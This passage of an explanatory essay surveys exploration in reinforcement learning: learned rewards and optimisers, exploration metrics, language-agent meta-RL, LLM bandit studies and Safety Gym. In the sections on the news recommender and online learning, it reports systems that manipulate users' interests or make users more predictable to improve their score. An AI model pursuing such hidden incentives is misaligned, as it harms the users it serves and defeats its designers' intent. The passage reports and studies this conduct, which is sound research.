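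Krueger and colleagues found evidence for two explanations of the cooperation. One is that the outer loop optimises reward over more steps than the agent's own training does. When they replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient loop, the agents cooperated if the loop maximised total reward over several steps, but not if it maximised reward over only one. Population-based training produced cooperation even with selection after every step, so it must also work in another way. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, and so earns 0, while an established defector earns −0.5. Selection on the latest reward alone can therefore favour cooperators.

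The second explanation also fits the Q-learning agents, which had no outer loop but cooperated most of the time in ten of the thirty runs. Here Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action. While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, repeatedly earns −0.5, and soon switches back. The averages are misleading because the agent mostly takes each action right after taking the same action, and it never learns that cooperating raises its reward on the next step.

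This result also needed a special starting point. The researchers started each agent in the cooperative state, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Agents without such help always learned to defect, but these agents kept cooperating through runs of 50,000 steps, so the cooperation wasn't just a brief effect of the starting point.

Krueger and colleagues mostly hid the incentive again by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive. In a population of ten with selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

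They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both users' interests and which users kept coming back. Population-based training, the outer loop, made the recommender's predictions improve faster, but it also changed the users faster. The simulation had such shifts built in, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased them, and only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Moving recommenders between groups of users did not reduce the effect.

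In the cooperation test, the outer loop was strong enough to overcome gradient descent. But population-based training is an unusually powerful outer loop because it copies the agents' weights directly and intervenes many times in each run.

### Learning a reward that makes agents explore

Some researchers deliberately build an outer loop that rewards across-episode exploration. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a network to produce rewards for other agents. Each agent starts with random weights and trains for a lifetime of many episodes. The agent's policy learns only from the network's intrinsic reward, while the network learns from the real reward that the agent collects over its lifetime. With θ for the policy's weights and η for the reward network's, the two updates are

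θ ← θ + α∇_θ E[intrinsic return of one episode]

η ← η + β∇_η E[real return of the whole lifetime]

where α and β are step sizes. The second update works out how a change in the intrinsic reward would change the policy's weights, and how those weights would affect later returns. Following this chain through thousands of policy updates is infeasible, so the researchers cut it off after a fixed number and trained another network to estimate the return for the rest of the lifetime.

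In the earlier example, the real episodic signal for trying the technique is −0.2. A reward network trained on the lifetime return can learn to reward the attempt, because the attempt gains 0.3 overall. The policy then learns to explore even though it is still trained to maximise reward only within a single episode.

Random ABC, one of the test environments, is a small grid with three objects. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a reward for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These rewards stay fixed for the lifetime. An agent that always chooses C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A once lowers the expected reward for that episode by 0.25, but an agent that has tried both A and C and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 per episode, which makes up for the loss within two further episodes.

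The policy can carry what it has learned about the objects from one episode to the next only through its weights, but the reward network has a memory of the whole lifetime. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the reward network steered the agent to A or C in the first episode, to the other in the second, and then back to A. It discouraged visits to B throughout. Agents trained this way came close to a nearly optimal, hand-designed exploration strategy.

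The network learned different behaviour in other environments. In one, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then encouraged it to keep returning there. Hand-designed novelty bonuses tended to keep the agent exploring after it had found the goal. In another environment, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise whichever one the agent currently preferred, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it adapt quickly.

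Zheng and colleagues then tested whether training on lifetime return mattered by training the reward network on the return of single episodes instead. Performance fell in Random ABC, in the version with swaps, and in a version where the agent needed a key to open the objects. This is the best evidence in the paper that training on lifetime return produces across-episode exploration, since the reward network still had memory of earlier episodes. The comparison with hand-designed bonuses is less informative, because those bonuses were not trained on earlier lifetimes.

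RL² performed better than the learned reward on the original tasks because its policy had already learned how to move around the grid. But when the researchers reversed the meaning of the movement actions, RL² did poorly, while the learned reward could still train new agents. The learned reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning.

This qualifies Shah's claim that a human-designed algorithm does the exploring across episodes. Engineers chose the lifetime return and the method for maximising it, but nobody wrote a rule to try A and then C. The policy's training treats each episode separately, so trying A is exploration across episodes, which only a suitable intrinsic reward can encourage. The reward network's training incentivises return over the whole lifetime, so the lifetime is the relevant episode and trying A is exploration within it. Zheng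 and colleagues describe their method as a form of RL² in which policy-gradient updates take the place of the recurrent network.

A learned component can therefore direct across-episode exploration without being a mesa-optimiser. The reward network adapts to the lifetime so far, but the experiments don't show that it compares plans or has a goal of its own. It also gets credit for the later gains, unlike Hubinger's agent.

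### Learning an update rule that explores

The outer loop can also learn the rule that changes the agent's weights. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, trained such a rule, called OPEN, to replace Adam in reinforcement learning. Besides the gradient, its inputs include how far training has progressed and how active the neuron next to each weight is. For the part of the agent that chooses actions, the rule also adds random noise:

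new update = ordinary update + α₃·δ·ε

Here ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, α₃ is a small fixed constant, and δ is an output of the learned rule. The rule can therefore control how much noise each weight receives and when. Because the noise stays in the weights, it can change the agent's choices in many situations and over many episodes, whereas the ε-greedy rule changes one action at a time.

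Goldie and colleagues trained OPEN by evolution. They made many slightly different copies of the rule, used each to train an agent, and moved the rule towards the copies that scored best. A copy's score was its agent's return at the end of training, with no separate reward for exploring. Low returns early in training therefore didn't lower the score, and some agents trained with OPEN started slowly and finished well.

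They tested the noise in Deep Sea, an environment designed to measure exploration. Each move to the right brings a small penalty, but moving right at every step earns a large reward. An agent choosing between left and right at random would earn that reward in about one in 16 episodes if each episode had 4 steps, and one in 67 million if each had 26. The gradient usually favours going left, because the agent experiences the penalties long before it finds the reward.

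The researchers trained rules with and without the noise on environments of sizes 4 to 26, and tested them on those sizes and larger ones. The rule with noise consistently did better in large environments. It did slightly worse in small ones, perhaps because it kept exploring after the agent had found the best policy. It also added more noise in larger environments, although it received no information about their size. So the outer loop had learned to adjust exploration to the agent's progress, which an engineer would otherwise have to do by hand.

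OPEN's exploration still depended partly on its engineers' design choices. They provided the output for noise, and the original version performed poorly in Deep Sea until they let it learn separate updates for the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates returns. In a shortened version of Breakout, removing the noise lowered performance but also left more neurons inactive, so the noise may help for reasons other than exploration. Deep Sea is better evidence that the noise helps the agent explore.

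Goldie and colleagues trained a separate rule for each of four small Atari-style games, and OPEN beat every other optimiser in three of them. When they trained one rule on all four games, OPEN was the only learned optimiser to score higher than Adam overall. They trained each main rule only once because of the computation required, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

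Later work has automated more of the learning algorithm. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, which learns an update rule from the experience of many agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that the rule can match or surpass human-designed methods on several sets of games. Oh and colleagues report that the rule learned to make its own predictions, some of which anticipate large rewards and how random the agent's future choices will be. These predictions could help regulate exploration, but their existence doesn't show that the rule uses them for that purpose.

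The length of a lifetime limits what these outer loops can encourage. DiscoRL's agents trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps each. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows the same procedure at a smaller scale, with lifetimes of 100,000 to 1 million steps, and then tests its rule on agents that train for 4 million. If exploring improves results only after 2 million steps, no agent in GREMLIN's training trains long enough to benefit, so the outer loop gets no direct evidence that exploring helps. The rule could then discourage exploration that would have helped in the longer test.

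### When training continues during use

In most of these experiments, training finishes before anyone relies on the agent, so a bad episode wastes only computing time. In online learning, the deployed policy has to balance both kinds of exploration, and its mistakes have real consequences. Hubinger gives the example of crashing an actual car to get more data about car crashes.

In the example with the unfamiliar technique, a deployed agent should try it only if at least five episodes of use remain, because the first four only make up for the loss from trying it. Whether training teaches the agent to do this depends on the algorithm. Shah said he thought he would still disagree with Hubinger about online learning, but would want to specify an algorithm first. If each update uses only the current episode's return, exploring still gets a signal of −0.2, however long the agent stays in use. If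 the return extends past the next update, it includes the benefit of whatever that update changed, and exploring gets a signal of +0.3 over eleven episodes.

The longer return makes the incentive correct but harder to learn from. Suppose returns vary independently between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.3. To detect the immediate loss of 0.2 at about two standard errors, the algorithm needs around 18 cases with exploration and 18 without. To detect the overall gain of 0.3, it needs around 88 of each, and each case covers eleven episodes. With limited data, the algorithm could easily detect the loss but not the gain.

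Online learning can also reveal incentives that nobody intended. Krueger and colleagues note that engineers often hide such incentives by training on data collected beforehand, which the model can't influence. They call this protection potentially brittle, because engineers who don't know they are relying on it may remove it by accident. For example, once a recommender learns from users who have already seen its recommendations, it could improve its score by making those users more predictable.

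A reader of Hubinger's second post proposed treating the whole sequence of episodes as one decision problem and judging the learning algorithm by its total regret. Both kinds of exploration would then count in the same way, and so would serious accidents. If trying the technique also carried a 0.3% chance of an accident with a loss of 100, that risk would cancel the overall gain of 0.3.

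## How do papers measure exploration?

Total regret is one of several scores that researchers use to compare exploring agents, and the choice of score can change the ranking. Suppose two agents play four episodes of the same task, in which the highest possible reward per episode is 1. Agent A finds a reward of 0.6 in the first episode and returns to it in every later episode. Agent B earns nothing for two episodes while exploring, then finds the reward of 1 and collects it twice. A visits three different states and B visits nine. Both agents have the mesa-objective of touching red crates, and A touches one while B touches three.

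| Measure | Stretch of time | Objective | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | Whole trial | Base | 2.4 | 2.0 | A |
| Cumulative return, discounted by 0.6 per episode | Whole trial, early episodes count more | Base | 1.31 | 0.58 | A |
| Regret (lower is better) | Whole trial | Base | 1.6 | 2.0 | A |
| Final-episode return | Fourth episode | Base | 0.6 | 1.0 | B |
| Full reward within two attempts | First two episodes | Base | no | no | neither |
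| Full reward within three attempts | First three episodes | Base | no | yes | B |
| States visited | Whole trial | None | 3 | 9 | B |
| Red crates touched | Whole trial | Mesa | 1 | 3 | B |

Two other common measures, entropy and information gain about the task, need more than a record of one trial. Entropy measures how much an agent's behaviour varies over repeated runs, and information gain depends on which other tasks the agent might have faced.

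### Returns and regret

Cumulative return adds up the return of every episode in a trial, G₁ + … + G_H. Norman and Clune used it to compare First-Explore with RL². It reflects both the reward an agent gives up by exploring and the reward it later earns as a result, but the comparison depends on when the trial ends. After a fifth episode A and B would be tied at 3.0, and after a sixth B would lead by 4.0 to 3.6. Discounting later episodes can't put B ahead over four episodes, because it gives more weight to the early ones, where A earns more.

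Final-episode return is G_H alone. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared meta-RL methods by their return in the last episode, after a few episodes of exploring. The measure suits a robot that can practise freely before it starts work. It ignores returns from the earlier episodes, so B would score the same if it had lost 100 in each of its first two episodes. Researchers can measure harm during practice separately, as Safety Gym does by counting constraint violations.

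For a bandit with T pulls, *DORA Explorer* (2026), a study of language models as exploring agents, gives the usual formula for regret:

R_T = T·μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(a_t) is that of the arm chosen at step t. On any one task, regret ranks agents in the same order as expected cumulative return, but it is more useful for comparing results from different tasks. If the best available reward had been 0.6, A's total of 2.4 would have meant a regret of zero instead of 1.6. The formula compares the agent with one that knew the best arm from the start, so some regret is unavoidable for any agent that has to find it. Researchers also have to know μ* to calculate regret, and they rarely do outside artificial tasks.

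### Coverage and entropy

State coverage is the number of different states an agent reaches, or that number as a share of all reachable states. Burda and colleagues, for example, counted the rooms their agent reached in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers can measure coverage over any period, and it doesn't depend on an objective, so an empty room counts as much as one with a key in it. Coverage can also increase with little change in reward. When the novelty bonus carried over between games, the agent reached more rooms, but its average score hardly changed.

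Action entropy, measured at a single step, is the quantity that OpenAI's entropy bonus rewarded in Dota 2. Trajectory entropy applies the same formula to whole episodes:

H = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the share of runs on the same task that follow exactly the sequence τ of states and actions. Neither version accounts for what the agent learns. Suppose a maze has eight routes, one of which leads to the door. An agent that picks a route at random in every episode has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08, however often it walks into the same dead end. An agent that tries the routes in a fixed order and remembers which ones have failed has an entropy of zero and always finds the door within eight episodes.

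### Information gained about the task

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure directly what an agent finds out. They trained one policy to explore and another to exploit, and rewarded the first for gathering experience that identifies the current task. Their measure is the mutual information between the task κ and the agent's experience, or how much the experience reduces uncertainty about κ. Up to a constant, it equals

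E[ Σ_t ln p(r_t, s_{t+1} | κ, s_t, a_t) − ln p(r_t, s_{t+1} | c_t, a_t) ]

where c_t is everything the agent has experienced up to step t. The first term shows how predictable the next reward and state are to someone who knows the task, and the second how predictable they are from experience alone. A step therefore counts as informative if its outcome would surprise the agent but not someone who knew the task.

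To estimate this, the researchers trained two networks to predict each outcome and gave only one of them the task's identity. The exploring policy's reward is the uninformed network's error minus the informed network's error, plus a share of the task's own reward. This avoids rewarding the agent for watching television static, since knowing the task doesn't help predict static. In a test with a patch of random noise, the informed network's average error in the patch was 1.312 late in training, but the difference between the two errors was only −0.006, so the agent stopped exploring there. Early in training, the informed network learned much faster than the other, and the reward behaved more like ordinary curiosity.

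Information about the task can still be useless. In the two-armed bandit, the safe arm pays 0.6. If the unknown arm pays 1 in 40% of tasks and 0 in the rest, pulling it yields 0.67 units of information (using natural logarithms). If it instead pays 0.5 or 0 with equal probability, pulling it yields 0.69. The second version scores slightly higher on this measure, even though neither result could lead the agent to prefer the unknown arm to the safe one.

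The information is also about the designers' list of tasks. If the tasks differ only in where the door is, an agent that cares only about red crates gets full credit for learning the door's location.

Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for gathering information during training but judged the results by final-episode return. On six sets of simulated movement tasks with sparse rewards, their method did substantially better than the alternatives, and it did much worse without the information reward. That is good evidence that the reward helped the exploiting policy on the base objective. It is less clear how much information each method gathered, because the only evidence is plots of a few agents' movements. In one plot, a simulated walker had to find out which speed earned a reward. It tried the possible speeds in its first episode and kept to the right one in its second.

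### Success within several attempts

For language models that act as agents, researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to test LaMer, a method that applies the idea behind RL² to language models. The main model tested was Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model.

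In LaMer, a trial consists of up to three attempts at the same task, and it ends at the first success. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection and a record of the attempt then go into its prompt. In training, the return for an action at step t of attempt n is

G_t⁽ⁿ⁾ = g_t⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ_{m>n} γ^{m−n} g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

where g_t⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted return from that step to the end of the same attempt, g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the whole return of a later attempt, and γ is the discount from one attempt to the next, which Jiang and colleagues set at 0.6. The reflections are trained too, on the reward from the attempt that follows. The incentivised episode is therefore the trial, and an early action gets credit for a later success that it made possible.

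The discount affects how much exploring is worthwhile. Suppose success at the first attempt counts as 1, the discount between attempts is 0.6, and there is no discounting within attempts. A first attempt that always fails but guarantees success at the second is then worth 0.6. An agent that guesses, with an independent 40% chance of success each time, does about as well over three attempts, so this kind of exploring is worthwhile only when guesses succeed less than 40% of the time. With a discount of 0.9, the threshold rises to 61%. In the experiments, 0.6 gave the best results in two environments and 0.9 in the third, the puzzle game MineSweeper.

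Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which every attempt at a task is independent. For each task, ordinary training used 24 attempts per update and LaMer used eight trials of up to three attempts, so both nominally used 24. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, which LaMer also uses to update its weights. The main tests were MineSweeper, Sokoban and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a description.

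The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column weights them as LaMer's training does, so success at the second attempt counts for 0.6 and at the third for 0.36. This again ignores the discounting within attempts.

| Task and method | First attempt | Within two | Within three | Weighted as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 49.6 |
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
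| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 60.4 |
| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 53.8 |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 79.5 |
| Webshop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.3 |

Within three attempts, LaMer leads by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. The paper's abstract gives these as 11, 14 and 19, with the last two in the wrong order. On the first attempt, LaMer trails GiGPO on MineSweeper and Webshop. On its own training objective, it leads by between five and seven points on all three tasks.

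LaMer's agents also did better on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of chore out of training. LaMer's agents succeeded on 81.0% and 50.2% of these, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

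### Do retries and varied behaviour show information-seeking?

A higher success rate over several attempts does not require learning between them. If an agent had an independent 44.1% chance of solving each MineSweeper board on each attempt, it would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than LaMer's 74.4%. Real boards differ in difficulty, so blind retries would gain less, but an agent could still produce the improvement by trying something different each time. GiGPO's gains might be small only because its agents keep repeating the same moves.

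Jiang and colleagues tested whether access to memory explained the difference. They gave GiGPO's agents the same reflections and records of earlier attempts, which reduced LaMer's lead after three attempts to 8.0 points on Sokoban and 14.0 on MineSweeper but increased it to 15.1 on Webshop. However, GiGPO's agents had never trained with this memory, so the remaining lead could come entirely from practice in using information rather than from seeking it better. Wiping the memory of LaMer's own agents between attempts would test this more directly by showing how much of the improvement remained.

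The contents of the memory also matter. In Sokoban, LaMer reached 56.4% when the memory held only reflections and 34.8% when it held only the records of earlier attempts, which is strong evidence that the reflections help. But a Sokoban board is fully visible from the start and the prompt explains the rules, so a first attempt can't reveal hidden facts about the level. The agent learns that its plan failed, and the improvement looks more like correcting a mistake than exploring.

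MineSweeper does have something to discover, because each attempt starts from the same initial state and an agent that hits a mine can avoid that square next time. But an agent could learn this without choosing moves to gather information, since a careless first attempt also reveals mines. LaMer's lower success on the first attempt is consistent with its agents giving up early success to gather information. It could also be a side effect of training, because each update used only eight first attempts per task for LaMer but 24 for GiGPO. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama model, LaMer did better than GiGPO even on the first attempt, so the method doesn't consistently sacrifice early success.

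The agents' written reflections don't settle this either. In one MineSweeper example from the paper, the agent plans to open a square because it isn't next to any open square, then contradicts itself by saying the square is next to an open one showing a 2.

Jiang and colleagues measured trajectory entropy by sampling several runs per task and counting how often identical ones occurred. The untrained model had the highest entropy and by far the lowest success rate, solving 8.6% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced entropy the most, while LaMer kept more of the untrained model's variety. The researchers interpret this as a better balance between exploration and exploitation. The variety may help, because an agent that always makes the same first move can't discover what other moves would reveal. But the untrained model varied its behaviour even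 more and had little success, so entropy is at best a sign that an agent could explore.

Evidence of information-seeking would have to come from the agent's choices. An agent that seeks information should make different first moves when it knows it has only one attempt, and it should prefer moves whose results would change its later plan. Pass@k and entropy don't measure either tendency.

### Training for the last episode

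Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the training objective from the total over a trial to the result of its last episode. Each episode earns its improvement on the previous one, R_n − R_{n−1}, with R₀ set to zero. Over three episodes the sum is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so the earlier results cancel out. For the two agents at the start, the same sum over four episodes gives A 0.6 and B 1.0, which puts B ahead.

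The cancellation is exact only without discounting, and Yang and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.6 between episodes. Ignoring discounting within episodes, their formula gives actions in the first episode a credit of 0.4R₁ − 0.12R₂ + 0.72R₃. The last episode counts most, but success in the first episode still adds to the return.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with MAGE, using three episodes per trial, and reported higher success than LaMer on all five of their tasks. In Webshop, MAGE reached 100%, GiGPO 79.7% and LaMer 70.3%. In Sokoban, MAGE reached 77.3%, GiGPO 71.9% and LaMer 68.8%. MAGE's agents succeeded in only 40.6% of Sokoban levels at first, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that early performance may trail other methods, because their objective gives agents little incentive to do well early on. Two of the tasks, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker,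 were played against opponents with fixed habits, so the agent could use early games to learn how its opponent played. MAGE won 67.2% of the noughts-and-crosses games, against 60.2% for LaMer, and tied with GiGPO at poker.

These results reverse the order of LaMer and GiGPO in Sokoban and Webshop. The experiments differed in several ways, including whether the model reasoned at length before acting, so the reversal has no single clear cause. It is also unclear which measure Yang and colleagues report, because they define their success rate as pass@k but label the main results as performance in the final episode. This matters for claims about improvement because pass@k, unlike success in the latest episode, can never fall as attempts accumulate.

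### Language models on bandits

Bandits make it easier to tell whether an agent failed to look for information or failed to use it. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) had language models choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt for each press included the results so far. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old.

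Total reward was too noisy to be informative. Over 100 presses, luck alone changes the total by about 4.9 points (one standard deviation), so an average over ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is about as large as the gap between Thompson sampling and the greedy rule, which was about 1.4 points. Running many more trials with GPT-4 would have been too expensive, so the researchers defined three other statistics that show failures sooner.

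A suffix failure is a run in which the agent never chooses the best arm after a given point, here the halfway mark. Without trying that arm again, the agent can't learn that dropping it was a mistake. A uniform-like failure is a run in which the agent keeps spreading its choices over all the arms instead of settling on the better ones. To detect this, the researchers multiplied the least-used arm's share of choices by the number of arms, which gives 1 for a perfectly even spread. The greedy fraction is the share of rounds in which the agent chose an arm with the best average reward so far.

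The table gives some of the results. The reward column shows the median reward, on a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse arm and 1 means always choosing the best one.

| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
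| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4 with a hint, a summary and step-by-step reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward over 100 presses than Thompson sampling, but it abandoned the best arm in half of its ten runs. The median stayed high because GPT-4 happened to settle on the best arm early in some runs. When the researchers extended the test to 500 presses, more than 60% of runs were suffix failures and the average reward fell well below that of the standard methods. The suffix failures in the shorter test therefore predicted a loss that did not yet appear in its rewards.

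When GPT-4 had to answer with probabilities, it had the opposite problem. It never abandoned the best arm in the second half, but it kept choosing the other arms nearly as often, so it failed to use what it had found. Only the last version in the table avoided both failures. Its prompt hinted at the need to explore, summarised the results for each arm and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

However, a suffix failure can come from gathering too little evidence or from misreading it. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a lower greedy fraction than Thompson sampling, so it wasn't just sticking with whichever arm looked best. An agent that misreads its results might drop the best arm even after gathering enough evidence for it. A longer test with 40 runs of each version supports this. The successful prompt, which summarised the results, had suffix failures in 3% of runs, while the same prompt with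 a raw list of results had them in 12%.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested separately how well models use information they already have. They gave models a history with the same number of results for each of five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. The models didn't need to explore, so any wrong answer was a failure to use the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, especially with long histories and small differences between the arms. Harris and Slivkins conclude that this weakness partly explains the failures of 2024. In a later version of the study, GPT-5-mini was right every time. On harder problems, where the best arm depended on changing circumstances, the models they tested still did worse than a simple linear regression.

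They also tested exploration separately, by asking models to suggest a short list of promising options from a very large set, such as possible titles for a paper with a given abstract. An ordinary bandit algorithm could then try out the suggestions. The models were much better than simple alternatives at making these suggestions, a skill that depends on knowing which options are plausible. The bandit algorithm still decides when to try an uncertain option and when to stop.

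The prompt can strongly affect whether a model explores at all. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the models tested when the prompt explicitly told it to explore, and that models without this instruction often committed early to a worse arm. A good score with such a prompt shows that a model can explore when told to, but it is weaker evidence that the model would explore without being told to because exploring served its goal.

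Training on bandits improves the reward but can make suffix failures more common. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on bandits with 50 steps and tested them over 300. In one version, the model earned a reward whenever it chose the same arm as UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. Training raised the larger model's average bandit reward from 0.79 to 1.05, slightly above UCB's 1.04. But in six of 64 runs (9.4%), the trained model had a suffix failure, meaning it never chose the best arm in the second half of the run. UCB had three in 64 runs (4.7%) and the untrained model had none in 64, so the difference between the trained model and UCB could be chance.

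The model's written reasoning suggests why this happened. For an arm that the agent has pulled N times by step t, the two bonuses are

UCB: C·√(ln t / N)

trained model: C·√(ln(N + 1) / N)

With C at 0.5, UCB's bonus for an arm with four pulls rises from 0.49 at step 50 to 0.60 at step 300, so the algorithm eventually tries a neglected arm again. The trained model's bonus stays at 0.32 until it next pulls the arm, so an arm that did badly at first may never be pulled again. The formula for this bonus appeared in 98% of the model's explanations, although the model often miscalculated the result. The formula also predicted the model's choices better than UCB's formula did.

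Whether this is worse exploration depends on the length of the run. An agent that will stop at step 300 may be right to give up on an uncertain arm, particularly if that arm is only slightly better than the one it already uses. Average reward measures performance in the run that took place, and a suffix failure suggests that the agent might keep missing the best arm in a longer run. *DORA Explorer* reports both, along with regret and the share of pulls that went to the best arm.

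### Scoring by the mesa-objective

None of these studies measures exploration against a mesa-objective that researchers had identified independently. The bandit tests, LaMer and MAGE use rewards their designers chose, and Zhang and colleagues' information measure uses the designers' tasks. Coverage and entropy don't refer to any objective. So nobody has yet filled in the red crates row in the first table for a real agent.

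Researchers couldn't determine B's objective from the same four episodes they use to score its exploration. If they inferred that its objective was to reach red crates because it touched three of them, B would score well whatever its actual objective was. They would first need evidence about the objective from other situations or from inside the network.

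## What does "better exploration" mean, and which claims depend on the answer?

Hubinger and Shah first disagreed about how to score exploration while discussing Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. Shah had said that algorithms for Safety Gym are meant to make the agent explore better. Hubinger asked whether "better" meant within an episode or across episodes, and whether it was judged by the base objective or the mesa-objective.

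### What Safety Gym measures

A robot in Safety Gym has to drive to a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. It should avoid hazards along the way, such as fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The program rearranges the layout at the start of each episode. It gives a reward for the task and, separately, a cost of 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

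maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the cost, and d is a limit that the engineers choose. Their episodes lasted 1,000 steps and d was 25.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the release, explains the separate limit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose reckless driving earns 10 more per hour and causes one extra collision every two hours. Any fine below 20 then makes recklessness profitable, and if fares double, the fine has to double too. With a constraint, engineers instead choose an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine. The Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested do this roughly as follows:

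λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

Here λ is the fine, J_c is the average cost per episode and α is a step size. The fine rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Ray and colleagues scored each training run on the final policy's return, the final policy's cost, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Shah described the cost rate as the total number of violations, but Ray and colleagues chose an average rather than a total so that they could compare runs of different lengths. The table gives results for three of their five methods, averaged over 18 environments and scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

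| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian fine | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The fine cut both the cost rate and the return to about a quarter. With Doggo, a four-legged robot that has to learn to walk, the same method had a normalised return of 0.0 and a cost rate of 0.218. That low cost rate is poor evidence of skilful exploration, because a robot that gets nowhere probably meets few hazards.

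The limit also allows a lot of harm during training. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode would include 250,000 of them. OpenAI said it hoped for a car that learns to avoid accidents "without actually having to experience them". Ray and colleagues note that standard methods can't do this if they don't store past experience or model the world, because they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

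An average over training can also hide when the harm occurred. Suppose two runs each last 10,000 episodes. The first has 100 unsafe steps per episode for the first 1,000 episodes and 15 per episode after that, for a cost rate of 0.0235. The second has 25 unsafe steps in every episode, for a cost rate of 0.025. The first run scores better even though it exceeded the limit by a wide margin for a tenth of training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can average away early harm and that the cost rate doesn't penalise instability.

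### What has replaced it

Safety Gym depended on a software package whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium*, keeping its three robots and adding new robots, tasks with several agents and more realistic camera images. They compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) also builds on Safety Gym and adds algorithms, robots and types of constraint.

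*CRAX*, a more recent successor, runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report training up to 200 times as fast as on comparable benchmarks. This speed let them train for 500 million steps and repeat each experiment ten times, whereas Ray and colleagues used at most 100 million steps and three repetitions. None of the seven safe methods they tested was best on every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

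CRAX's main results measure only the final policy. A method counts as safe on a task if its trained agent's cost averages less than 25 per evaluation episode, however high the cost was during training. Some of these costs grow with the severity of the violation, so a cost of 25 needn't mean 25 unsafe steps. Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training only as a supplement. A method that crashes constantly while learning but stops crashing by the end could therefore win CRAX's main comparison and do badly on Safety Gym's cost rate.

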